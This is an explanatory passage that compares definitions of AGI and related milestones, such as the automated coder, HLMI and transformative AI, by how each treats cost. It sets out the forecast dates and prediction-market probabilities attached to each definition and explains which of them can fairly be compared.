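| Human engineer | $1 million | $1 million |

The automated coder must cost no more than half as much as the engineers at the first company, but it may cost up to five times as much at the second. Whenever a company's compute budget is more than 20 times what it pays its engineers, the limit is higher than their wages, and the automated coder doesn't have to be cheaper than people. The AI Futures Project describes the automated coder as having a "weaker efficiency requirement".

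AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the milestone as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's August 2026 update uses almost the same words. Neither definition includes the 5%.

Cost still matters to such a choice, but the AI doesn't have to be cheaper. Suppose AI alone would produce software worth $5 billion a year at a cost of $2 billion, while the engineers alone would produce software worth $2 billion at a cost of $1 billion. The company would gain $3 billion by keeping the AI and $1 billion by keeping the engineers, so it would dismiss the engineers even though the AI costs twice as much. If both produced the same software, the company would choose whichever was cheaper.

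In the first of the two updates, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August, when the project also clarified that they assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowing it down.

The change of milestone allows a rare comparison between two levels of efficiency. With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model predicted the automated coder in late 2030 and the superhuman coder in December 2031, so the much stricter requirement added about a year. This difference is approximate, because the first date is the median of many simulations and the second comes from a single run with median settings. The difference also reflects both cost and speed, not cost alone. But both dates come from one forecaster using one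 model, which avoids most of the problems of comparing different surveys.

The project also limits computing power for a much broader milestone, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs at a time with half of the country's AI computing power. If, to use invented figures, that half cost $200 billion a year and a tenth of the jobs came to three million, the limit would be about $67,000 a year per job. The AI could then cost more than a worker paid $40,000, but it would have to cost far less than one paid $200,000.

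### Growth, revenue and profit

Definitions based on economic results rarely mention cost, but someone usually has to be able to afford a machine before it can have much effect. Ajeya Cotra's growth-based definition of transformative AI refers to profitable use. Her 2020 report, which gave a median of 2050, required an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. AI could have such an impact through a few very valuable uses, such as scientific research, while people remained cheaper at many ordinary jobs.

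LEAP's experts seem to consider something like this possible. On a ten-level scale of technologies' impact on society, they gave AI on average a 24% chance of reaching level 9 (agriculture) by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10 (the rise of humans), for a total of 35%. Yet their median answers imply only about a 20% chance that most of the panel will have recognised AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may be because the 35% comes from averages and the 20% from medians.

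Revenue is easier to measure than impact. The forecasters who built the December 2025 model considered extrapolating AI companies' revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. Starting from about $20 billion a year and growing by a factor of 4.1 annually, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. They gave this method some weight in their overall views, but noted that fast-growing industries have always levelled off before and that nobody knows how much revenue would amount to AGI.

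High revenue shows that customers find AI worth its price, which may still be higher than a worker's. If employers use the $900 machine for a million jobs because its work is better, its maker takes in $900 million, which could be enough to reach a revenue threshold. Revenue could then fall as the machine became much cheaper. At $40 a job, the maker would take in less than before unless it sold at least 22.5 times as many jobs.

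A company can also earn revenue by selling at a loss. A profit threshold would rule that out, at least if profit were counted after the costs of both training and running the models. Such a threshold would be practical in a contract, and AgentWiki's *AGI Definition* describes companies' efforts to find measurable thresholds for both contractual and technical purposes. But profit also depends on what customers will pay, so even a very profitable AI might cost more than the people who could do the same work.

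### Markets that wait for an announcement

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Kalshi, an American exchange, has such markets on AGI. Their rules are clear, but they include no cost condition and no test of what the AI can do.

Solflare's market *When will any company achieve AGI?* pays out if any company officially and explicitly announces that it has achieved AGI. Descriptions such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. In June 2026, traders put the chance of such an announcement at 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031.

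Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* requires only that OpenAI announce that it has achieved AGI. In April 2026, the price implied a 26% chance of such an announcement before 2028 and a 44% chance before 2030.

A company could announce AGI based on a system that cost $1 million per run, or it could have a cheap and capable system and avoid the word AGI for fear of regulation. If OpenAI followed its own charter, cost would not affect its decision. Traders on the broader market put the probability of an announcement before 2031 only nine percentage points above that of one before 2029. They seem to expect a company to use the word either soon or not for a long time, which may have more to do with publicity than with technology.

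### Which dates can be compared?

The table compares the main definitions and gives the most recent date or probability available for each, with the time of the forecast in brackets.

| Definition | Treatment of cost | Human benchmark | Range of tasks | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, ESPAI | Cheaper than human workers | Human workers | Every task | 2042 (December 2024) |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | At most five times the human cost | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists (spring 2026) |
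| AGI, OpenAI | None | Humans | Most economically valuable work | None |
| General AI, Metaculus | None | At least some people | Four tests | October 2032 (July 2026) |
| Superhuman coder, Lifland and Jurkovic | 5% of compute for 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast | The company's best engineer | Coding for AI research | December 2031 (December 2025) |
| Automated coder, AI Futures Project | 5% of compute in 2025, the company's preference in 2026 | The company's coding staff | Coding at an AI company | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 (early 2026) |
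| Transformative AI, Cotra | Implied by economic impact | None | Not specified | 2050 (2020) |
| AGI announcement, Solflare | None | None | Whatever the company calls AGI | 64% before 2029 (June 2026) |

Forecasts are safest to compare when they use the same definition. LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same weeks, so the three-year gap between their medians reflects a difference of opinion. The two coder milestones can also be compared if both dates come from the December 2025 model.

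HLMI and LEAP's AGI both include a cost condition, so their dates can be compared with care. The rough figure of 2057 for LEAP suits this comparison better than 2050, with an allowance of about a year for the difference between the two cost limits. Physical work and the choice of experts could easily matter more.

The coder dates should not be compared with either of them, because programming is only one occupation. Kokotajlo's 2028 is 14 years earlier than ESPAI's 2042, but someone could consistently hold both views if they expected AI to master programming long before other occupations, such as plumbing. The announcement markets can't be compared with any of the others, because a company can declare AGI at any time.
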